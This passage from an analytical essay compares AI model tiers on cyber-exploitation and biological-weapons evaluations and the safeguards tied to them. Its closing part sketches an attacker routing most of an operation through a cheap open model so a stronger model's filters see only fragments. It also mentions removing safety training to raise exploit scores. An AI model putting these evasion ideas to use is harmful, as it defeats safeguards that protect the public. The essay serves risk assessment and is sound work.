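A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each step completes a 20-step chain about 36% of the time (0.95^20). With 90% success per step, the figure is about 12%. A small difference on single steps therefore becomes a difference of about three times over the whole chain. This matters more for exploits than for office reports, because an exploit with one broken step usually does nothing, while a report with one weak paragraph can still win a comparison.

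This explanation can be tested against the published results. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log(success) = n × log(p). If both models attempt the same chain, dividing one model's log(success) by the other's cancels n. When failures are rare at each step, the result is roughly the ratio of the models' failure rates per step. For partial control on Firefox, log(0.132) / log(0.688) is about 5.4, so Sonnet 5 would have to fail at each step about 5.4 times as often as Opus 4.8, however many steps there are.

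| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet's implied failure rate per step, relative to Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal tasks, in Artificial Analysis' version | 5.0% | 7.5% | 1.2 times |
| Toolathlon | 54.3% | 59.9% | 1.2 times |
| OSS-Fuzz, any score | 54.5% | 61.5% | 1.2 times |
| CyberGym | 52.7% | 78.1% | 2.6 times |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 13.2% | 68.8% | 5.4 times |

Sonnet 5 seems to be much worse than Opus 4.8 at the particular steps that exploits require. The length of the tasks can't fully explain the gap between the models. If Sonnet were slightly less reliable at every kind of step, and long chains only magnified this, the ratios in the last column would be roughly constant, but they range from 1.2 to 5.4. The legal tasks are very long, yet they have one of the lowest ratios.

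This calculation is rough because it treats all tasks within a test as equally hard. Impossible tasks push the ratio towards 1, so leaving them out of Toolathlon raises its ratio from about 1.2 to 1.5. The OSS-Fuzz row also depends on the disputed figure for Opus. Correcting for either problem would still leave a large gap with the Firefox test.

Both explanations can be partly true. A model with less exposure to security work would fail more often at each step, and a long chain of steps would magnify the difference.

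### Evidence that would separate them

Recording where each attempt stops would help. If small errors at every step were the cause, a model would lose some attempts at each stage. If it lacked a particular skill, its attempts would pile up at the stage that needs it. Lee and Brumley published this information for an earlier set of models. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each level in at least one of three attempts:

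| Level reached | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 21 | 24 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 10 | 12 | 35 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each got through the first two transitions about half the time. If they had done equally well at the next one, each would have escaped the sandbox on five or six flaws, but neither ever did. Escaping seems to require something that both models lacked. Running out of turns doesn't explain this well, since failed attempts stalled with very different amounts of their turn budget left. Cheng and colleagues likewise describe the sandbox as a capability cliff.

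This pattern counts against the simplest version of the chain explanation, in which every step is about equally hard. The pattern doesn't explain the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, because the older Sonnet and Opus stopped at the same point. The same table for the two newer models would show whether Opus 4.8 pulls ahead gradually or mainly at the sandbox.

An evaluator could also start both models partway through, with the earlier stages already done and checked. If Sonnet 5 then performed nearly as well as Opus 4.8 on each remaining stage, the length of the chain would be the main problem. If it still failed at one stage, it would probably be missing a skill. It would be useful to compare both models on a non-security programming task of similar length.

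Testing the effect of training is harder for outsiders, but Anthropic could train a copy of Sonnet 5 on security tasks and see how quickly it catches up. If a small amount of training improved it rapidly, that would suggest Sonnet already had the general ability and lacked only security training. That would be worrying, because someone who stole the model could train it the same way. Anthropic could more simply disclose how much security training Opus 4.8 received.

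### What this means for comparing models

The tie on office work did not carry over to cybersecurity, though it had for the previous pair of models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were about equal on GDPval-AA in February, and hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives their CyberGym scores as 65% and 67%. Someone who used that pair to predict cyber ability from office scores would have been wrong about the next pair by 25 percentage points. Lee and Brumley also found little difference between Sonnet 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 on ExploitBench, where Sonnet cost more per attempt, at $35 to $30.

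In this case, relying on office scores would have led Anthropic to overestimate the cheaper model. That is the safer mistake, but office scores could also lead a developer to underestimate a model.

The order of the tiers can also change from test to test. Sonnet 5 beat Opus 4.7 at writing a compiler and had a higher maximum than Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz. hugobowne reports that on the earlier run of the Firefox test, with the two easiest bugs removed, Sonnet 4.6 had at least partial success in 12.0% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 7.6%. Each of these results could be partly luck, but together they make it risky to assume that a Sonnet model is weaker than an Opus model at an untested task.

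These exceptions don't undermine Anthropic's bounding argument for AI research, because that argument compares Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5, which did better on all five tasks. An argument based on Opus 4.7 would have failed on the compiler task. Anthropic is slightly inconsistent about this, saying in one place that Sonnet 5's results on the automated tests were lower than Opus 4.7's and in another naming the compiler task as an exception.

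*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic skipped some testing of that model because of a comparison that doesn't necessarily justify skipping it. The objection partly applies to Sonnet 5 too, since Anthropic skipped the staff survey and inferred the answer from automated tasks. It applies much less to cybersecurity, where Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 directly. Those tests are automated and need no volunteers, so there is little reason to replace them with a comparison to a flagship. Without them, Anthropic would not have known that Sonnet 5 scored lower than the older Sonnet on CyberGym.

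## Biological-weapons thresholds and the cheapest Claude tier: from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5

Sonnet 5 was far behind Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but their scores are much closer on tests related to known biological weapons. Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest tier, has also caught up enough for the company to change its safeguards. In October 2025, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a lighter safety standard than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. A year later, it gave Haiku 5.5 the same biological safeguards as Opus 5. The tiers' scores still differ on most tests related to novel weapons.

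### Safety levels and the newer thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a standard that set stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic kept Haiku 4.5 under the ASL-2 standard because its tests ruled out the need for ASL-3. In biology, this meant the model was well below the point where it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. Haiku 4.5 also did not reach the ASL-3 checkpoint for autonomous software work.

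Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, the new version relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and the system card for each new model explains what has changed.

The CB-1 threshold is almost the same as the biological part of ASL-3, but it also covers chemical weapons and is limited to known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is much higher because the model has to replace a world-leading specialist across the whole project, from design to use.

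The earlier version of CB-2 was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the policy changes. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but the threshold now looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly speed up a team of ordinary experts without replacing a world-leading one.

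In the system card, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the earlier wording, that might have been enough to cross the threshold.

### Why Haiku 4.5 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic judged Haiku 4.5 largely by comparing it with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May 2025. It used only automated tests and reported the results of whichever saved version of the model scored highest on most of them:

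| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench: protocol questions | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| LAB-Bench: sequence questions | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LAB-Bench: cloning questions | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| LAB-Bench: reading figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| VCT | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

LAB-Bench is a set of biology research questions. VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test, contains virology questions that include images. The two models scored about the same on a fifth test, which covered the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic concluded that Haiku was clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of the five tests, and that the results as a whole were enough to rule out the need for ASL-3.

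That conclusion depended more on the comparison with Sonnet 4 than on low scores. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.32 on VCT, well above the expert average of 0.221, which Anthropic's later system card for Sonnet 5 treats as a notable level. Haiku 4.5 also scored 0.76 on the first virology task. Eight months later, Sonnet 5, which Anthropic treats as having CB-1 capabilities, scored only slightly higher, at 0.79.

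The second virology task gives the clearest reason to treat the two models differently. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.17 and Sonnet 5 scored above 0.80. Each long task has two parts, and the published totals are close to the product of the scores on those parts. On the second task, Haiku scored 0.19 on one part and 0.87 on the other:

0.19 × 0.87 ≈ 0.17

Multiplying the scores makes sense if a project needs both parts to work, but it also means that improving one skill can raise the total a lot. If Haiku's weaker score had been 0.95, its total would have been about 0.83, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. A large margin below a threshold can therefore disappear within one model generation, even if most of the model's skills barely improve.

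Haiku 4.5 had caught up with Sonnet 4 at ordinary programming as well as biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims to lower the entry barrier for advanced AI models* reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. Haiku 4.5 was weaker in cybersecurity, where it solved 15 of 32 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 22.

### Small gaps on known agents

By June 2026, the middle tier was close to Opus on VCT. The last column of this table shows each model's odds of a right answer relative to Sonnet 5's. The scores for the two 2025 models come from Haiku 4.5's system card, and the rest come from Anthropic.

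| | VCT score | Odds relative to Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert average | 0.221 | 0.35 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Sonnet 4 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 1.56 |

On VCT, Opus 4.8's odds of success were only 8% higher than Sonnet 5's, whereas its odds of gaining at least partial control in the Firefox test were more than 14 times higher. Opus 4.8's predecessor, Opus 4.7, also beat it on VCT by a wider margin than it beat Sonnet 5. Score differences of a few hundredths are therefore weak evidence of which tier is more capable.

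All of these scores are far from the maximum, so saturation doesn't explain the narrow gap. It is slightly surprising, since Sonnet 5.5 was clearly behind Opus 5.5 on a general test of factual recall. VCT may depend less on rare facts than it appears to, or the literature on known agents may be extensive enough for a cheaper model to learn most of what the test covers.

The other tests for known weapons had similar results. Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 on the first long virology task, 0.03 more than Sonnet 5. On the DNA-screening test, Sonnet 5 succeeded for five of ten targets, while Anthropic's threshold for its lower level of concern is all ten. Anthropic doubts that small differences on this test reflect differences in real-world success.

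Sonnet 5.5 was close to Opus 5.5 on three automated CB-1 tests in September, according to Anthropic. It matched or beat Sonnet 5 on all three.

### Haiku 5.5

Anthropic used four automated tests for CB-1 when it assessed Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The model scored about as well as Sonnet 5 or better, but below Opus 5. If VCT was one of the four, as it was for Sonnet 5, Haiku's VCT score rose from 0.32 to roughly 0.45 or more in a year. Anthropic already treated Sonnet 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so treating Haiku 5.5 differently would have been hard to justify.

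The cheapest tier still lags in some areas. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic treats both models as having CB-1 capabilities.

How readily a model refuses is separate from what it can do. Help Net Security also reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt. By contrast, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons. The Haiku result does not include the real-time filters that Anthropic runs alongside the model, but it means those filters have to catch more on a model that Anthropic sells for high-volume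 use by other companies' software.

### Larger gaps on novel weapons

On novel weapons, Anthropic rates Sonnet 5.5 not only well below Opus 5.5 but also no higher than Opus 5. It places Haiku 5.5 above Sonnet 5 and below Opus 5. The resulting safeguards are as follows:

| Biological safeguards | Models |
|---|---|
| Filters for help with known weapons | Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 |
| Broader filters that also restrict some legitimate research | Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |

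Anthropic judges all seven models to be below CB-2, so the broader filters amount to an intermediate level that the two thresholds don't define. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the filters use smaller AI systems to check each request. When these systems detect a restricted biology task, Opus 5 answers in place of Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that an update cut these reroutings by about 85% in testing, but that questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them.

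In practice, Opus 5 marks the dividing line. Anthropic accepts that users can get help from Opus 5, with the ordinary filters in place, even on questions it won't let Fable 5 answer. Sending Sonnet 5.5's questions to Opus 5 would achieve nothing if Opus 5 is at least as capable. But this reasoning depends on a rough estimate that Sonnet 5.5 is no better than Opus 5. For example, Anthropic places Haiku 5.5 "well below" Sonnet 5.5 but only "below" Opus 5, when it should be well below both if that estimate is right.

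Cheaper models beat more expensive ones on parts of the novel-weapon tests. Both tests came from a partnership with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, a model estimates whether each of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Models made eight attempts under each of five conditions. In one condition they could use only reasoning, in another they could use an existing protein model, and in the other three they could train their own model, each time on a different data set. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 outperformed both Opus models, with several exceptions in the conditions where it trained its own model.

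Those exceptions weaken the case that Sonnet 5 was better at biology. In two of the training conditions, every model except Mythos 5 did much worse than it had with reasoning alone. Anthropic took this as a sign that Sonnet 5 does not yet use good scientific judgement when some of the data could mislead it. Someone developing a new weapon would probably have to work with such data often.

The second is the RNA test, which has separate scores for predicting sequences' properties and for designing new sequences. Dyno has given it to 57 people from the field since 2018. Sonnet 5 beat 90% of them at prediction but fewer than 75% at design. Haiku 5.5 outscored Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 only at prediction.

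A pair of protein tests in the Mythos 5.1 summary from Anthropic shows the same difference between judging existing designs and creating new ones. They measure general research skill rather than help with weapons:

| Model | Creating new proteins | Ranking existing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 20.2% | 41.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Opus 5 | 42.4% | 48.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 46.0% | 49.3% |

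Sonnet 5's score was 86% of Opus 5's at ranking and 48% at creating. Cheaper models seem to catch up first at making predictions about examples they are given. A developer that tested only prediction would therefore overestimate how close its tiers are in the skills needed for a novel weapon.

Even the design tests cover only part of what CB-2 describes. Anthropic's strongest evidence that its flagships are below the threshold came from experts who worked with those models, and Haiku 5.5 had no such expert sessions. The experts found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that a user without expertise in the area did not notice.

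MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, discusses this dependence on human work. It identifies the RNA task, from May, as the newest automated CB-2 test its authors know of. Anthropic holds its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so a bounding argument based on that model inherits the uncertainty.

### From virology questions to laboratory work

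A high VCT score doesn't show that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. SecureBio, which developed VCT with the Center for AI Safety, classes it as a static evaluation, meaning it measures knowledge through questions and answers. A novice using a model also has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer, and carry out delicate work by hand. The novice may fail to notice or describe a problem that the model could explain how to fix.

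A randomised trial published in February 2026 measured this more directly. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. The main measure was completing the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in the laboratory, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

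Sonnet 4, a model from the same period as the trial, scored 0.36 on VCT, well above the expert average. If beating experts at virology questions were enough to make novices succeed, the trial's AI group should have done much better. The expert baseline is therefore a poor indicator of when a model becomes dangerous in a novice's hands.

The result doesn't carry over to the models of late 2026. They know more and are much better at long tasks and at interpreting images, so they might notice a mistake that a novice overlooked. Repeating the trial with Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would be more informative than further VCT scores. With enough participants, it could also show whether the two tiers perform as similarly in the laboratory as they do on written tests.

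### Why CB-1 treatment is a precaution

Anthropic's reasons for treating models as having CB-1 capabilities go back to 2025, when its tests left it unable to rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help ASL-3 was meant to address. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards, according to its evaluation summary. More recently, it justified the same treatment for Sonnet 5 partly on the grounds that the model was broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which it had "conservatively" treated as having CB-1 capabilities. Haiku 5.5 then scored about as well as Sonnet 5.

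This is the bounding argument in reverse, where a model at least as capable as one with safeguards gets safeguards too. This is a sound rule for deciding on protections, but it carries forward the original uncertainty, and none of these steps required anyone to show that Haiku 5.5 helps a novice make a weapon.

The evidence that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold is stronger for some models than for others. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview has likely crossed it and that the model's specific advice could save even experts time. Haiku 5.5 also gets CB-1 treatment, but that doesn't mean it has shown the same ability.

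A precaution can be sensible even when the danger is improbable. Suppose safeguards have a cost C, and would prevent harm H if the model really does provide significant help, which has probability p. They are worth applying when:

p × H > C

If the harm is 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, they are justified once p exceeds 0.1%. Anthropic doesn't publish such a calculation, and nobody could estimate the numbers with much confidence. Anthropic describes the remaining risk from Sonnet 5 as both "low" and "very low" in a single system card. But the example shows why it can make sense to give a model CB-1 treatment while believing that it is probably not very useful to a novice.

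### Seventeen months from flagship to cheapest tier

The first model in each tier to receive ASL-3 safeguards or their later equivalent was:

| Tier | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus 4 | May 2025 |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| Haiku | Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 |

The classification took about four months to reach the middle tier and 17 to reach the cheapest. Seventeen months is an upper limit on how long the ability itself took to reach the cheapest tier, because Anthropic released no new Haiku between October 2025 and October 2026. A small model as capable as Haiku 5.5 might have been possible months earlier.

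Prices fell over the same period. In October 2025, the cheapest Claude model under ASL-3 was Sonnet 4.5, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs a thirtieth as much for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

The 17-month figure is less exact because Anthropic's policy changed. In 2025, Anthropic tried to show that Haiku 4.5 did not need ASL-3. Under the newer policy, once Anthropic has applied strong enough safeguards, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold. That makes it easier to treat a borderline model as dangerous than to prove that it isn't. Given its VCT score, Haiku 4.5 might have received CB-1 treatment under the 2026 rules, and the classification would then have reached the cheapest tier in about five months.

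The rewrite probably doesn't account for the whole change, however. The question behind CB-1 is nearly the same as before, and Anthropic describes the current safeguards as at least as strong as the old ASL-3 protections. Haiku 4.5 stayed under ASL-2 because its results were similar to Sonnet 4's. Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Sonnet 5 or better, and Sonnet 5 was well ahead of Sonnet 4 on VCT and both long virology tasks, so that argument would probably have failed for Haiku 5.5 even under the old policy.

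## Finding software flaws and exploiting them: Claude Opus 5, small open models and Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Attacking software through a new flaw requires finding the flaw and then writing an exploit for it. A single cyber score can combine these skills, and cheaper models are often much closer to flagships at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 5 showed this pattern in July 2026 when Anthropic compared it with the more expensive Mythos 5. Small open models and Microsoft's compact MAI-Cyber-1-Flash have also done well at finding flaws, but with help from people, software or a larger model.

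### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Opus 5 launched at half the price of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares the models on three tests it had also used for Sonnet 5, and on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks from the security firm Irregular:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
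| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial control in 250 trials | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: full exploits | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: average stages, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

On OSS-Fuzz, which gives models no hints about where the flaws are, Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding them. It completed fewer exploits, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much by chance about 5% of the time.

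The Firefox test gives firmer evidence of a gap in exploitation. When Opus 5 gained at least partial control, it achieved a full exploit 60% of the time, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Every model in this test starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the similar partial scores are weak evidence for Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws.

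On ExploitBench, Opus 5 completed only 6% fewer stages than Mythos 5 but produced 25% fewer complete exploits. An average across stages can therefore understate the difference in models' ability to complete an exploit.

The OSS-Fuzz row also helps settle the conflicting figures for Opus 4.8. The newer card lists Opus 4.8's success rate as 38.5%, which matches the news report rather than the Sonnet 5 card. Sonnet 5 was therefore probably better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws without clues, though it was far worse at exploiting them in Firefox. Sonnet 5 also did much worse on CyberGym, which starts from a description of the flaw, so even finding flaws involves more than one skill.

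An Anthropic study of 18 security patches separates the two skills more directly. The models first had to work out from each patch how to trigger the flaw it fixed. Opus 4.8 did this for 11 patches and Mythos Preview for 14. The models then tried to turn the crashes they had triggered into working exploits, and Opus 4.8 produced two while Mythos Preview produced eight. The counts are small and the models didn't all start from the same flaws, but the gap again widened at the exploit stage.

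### Two hours and six hours

Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when both had two hours per task. With six hours, Opus 5 fell behind, as the blogger Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's version of this test has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to write a working exploit.

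A simple example shows how extra time can widen a gap. Suppose both models solve 100 easy tasks within the first hour. On another 100 hard tasks, the flagship has a 15% chance of success in each hour and the cheaper model has 5%. The expected number of tasks solved after t hours is:

flagship: 100 + 100 × (1 − 0.85^t)

cheaper model: 100 + 100 × (1 − 0.95^t)

After two hours, the flagship has solved about 128 tasks and the cheaper model 110. After six hours, they have solved 162 and 126, so the gap has doubled from 18 to 36. In a short test, most of the tasks solved are easy ones that both models can do.

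The opposite happened on AA-Briefcase, where maximum effort closed the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Extra work seems to help a cheaper model catch up when it mainly needs to read more files and check its output, but it helps less when the model lacks a skill that the remaining tasks require. Evaluators can't assume that a bigger budget will always shrink the gap between tiers, and a serious attacker may have far longer than six hours.

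In ExploitGym, Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so a model that judged more leniently could have scored higher.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a more even verdict on an early version of Opus 5. It used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic reproduces the findings in the system card:

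- On The Last Ones, a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- On Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model. On average, though, it completed fewer steps than either Mythos model.
- On Cooling Tower, an industrial system, it did not finish, but it averaged more steps than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview has ever finished this range, in three of ten attempts.

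AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they have a way in. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference between the models. Zvi doesn't think Opus 5 belongs in the same category as Mythos 5.

Differences between the tests partly explain why the results seem contradictory. AISI fills its ranges with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, whereas the Firefox test requires a new exploit for a particular flaw. A model that is weak at writing exploits can still get through a badly maintained network. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders, and AISI tells the model its starting point and objective, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against well-defended targets. However, AISI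 expects performance to improve with more tokens.

Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 partly separate finding flaws from exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, all users may search source code for flaws, but Anthropic blocks exploit writing, penetration testing and searches of compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people with the source code are more often defenders. But attackers also have the source code for open-source software.

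Zvi suspects that Opus 5's smaller size and lack of targeted cyber training limit its ability to exploit software flaws. He expects neither to keep cheaper models behind for long.

### AISLE's test of small open models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave examples of flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in another, OpenBSD. Within days, AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws, gave the same code to much cheaper models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, reports that all eight models he tried on the FreeBSD code found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

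Fort gave each model the function that contained the flaw, together with some explanation and sometimes a hint. The models had one call each and no tools. They did much less consistently on the OpenBSD flaw, which requires subtler reasoning. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, Fort ran both versions three times:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
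|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Three models called the code vulnerable every time, whether or not it was, so nobody could tell from their verdicts alone whether a flaw was present. Their explanations of the real flaw were still largely correct.

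False alarms matter even more in a whole project. Suppose 35 of a project's 35,000 files contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 35 but also flags 10% of the other files would raise about 100 false alarms for every real flaw.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE's test didn't show that a cheap model could find these flaws if simply pointed at a large codebase. Fort had conceded this and called his results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search. But he argued that a well-designed system narrows the search before a model looks closely, as Anthropic's did by ranking files.

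In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested this reply with a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model. The model writes a security briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and reviews its findings several times to remove mistakes. Using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, the scanner checked about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of possible flaws passed the automatic review. Fort checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. When he published, the maintainers had confirmed at least one bug, and the security team was still assessing the memory error. All the scans and tests cost under $100.

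This is a good answer to the objection that small models need someone to show them the right function. The repeated review helped too. On the file with the flaw that Mythos Preview had found, GPT-OSS-20b now detected the flaw in two of three runs. On the repaired version, it didn't report the flaw in any of three runs.

However, that test doesn't show that the flaw would have ranked among the few dozen candidates Fort checked in a full scan. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier. The final check relied on a person and coding assistants rather than the small model alone.

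AISLE sells the system around a model, so it has a commercial reason to argue that the system matters more than the model. Fort openly promotes the product in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. This commercial interest is a reason to discount his broader claims, though he published the transcripts, the scanner and results that count against his argument. Anthropic would also benefit if Mythos seems unique.

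An outside review largely supports the narrower claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of three to 13 months) on cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits. According to the review, the model's lead in finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose in May to 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

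The two skills also overlap. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real. AISLE's models only discussed exploits, and Fort accepts that Mythos may have a real advantage in building them.

### A small model inside a large system

Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in July 2026 for selected customers of MDASH, its system for finding and repairing software flaws. The model has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion for each token, which makes it cheap to run. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said it beat Mythos on CyberGym by 12 percentage points at half the cost. Kobsik (2026) points out in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* that this result required MDASH, which still sends hard tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models.

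MDASH coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model*. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that the small MAI-Cyber-1-Flash model does about 95% of the system's work and GPT-5.4 does the most demanding part. Together they scored 95.95% on CyberGym, compared with about 83% for Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

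Doing 95% of the work is very different from being able to solve 95% of the tasks alone. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each step has a 5% chance of going to GPT-5.4. The chance that a task needs GPT-5.4 at least once is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

In this example, the small model would do 95% of the steps but finish only 36% of the tasks without help. The real numbers could be better or worse, since hard steps probably cluster in certain tasks.

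Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that MDASH scored 88.4% before Microsoft replaced 80% of its models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, so the system was already about five points ahead of Mythos. The rise to 95.95% is decent evidence that the small model is useful inside MDASH, but it doesn't show how the model would do on its own. To compare the two models, Microsoft would have to test the small model alone or run Mythos inside MDASH.

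Microsoft did test the small model alone on ExploitGym, where it scored zero in all three categories. Refusals may explain part of this, because the version Microsoft tested had safety training against doing offensive work. The model might score higher if someone removed that training, but the zeros are not evidence that it rivals Mythos at exploits.

CyberGym is also a poor test for comparing systems this strong. Anthropic dropped it as saturated three days before Microsoft's announcement. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, which puts the highest meaningful score at about 95%, slightly below Microsoft's result. Because the test covers only known flaws, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find unknown ones or build full exploits.

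A risk assessment should therefore cover both the small model alone and the system that customers use. An attacker could use the same arrangement, running a cheap open model for most of an operation and sending a few difficult steps to a stronger commercial one. The stronger model's filters would receive only fragments of the operation, which might make the attack harder to detect.

### How far open-weight models trail

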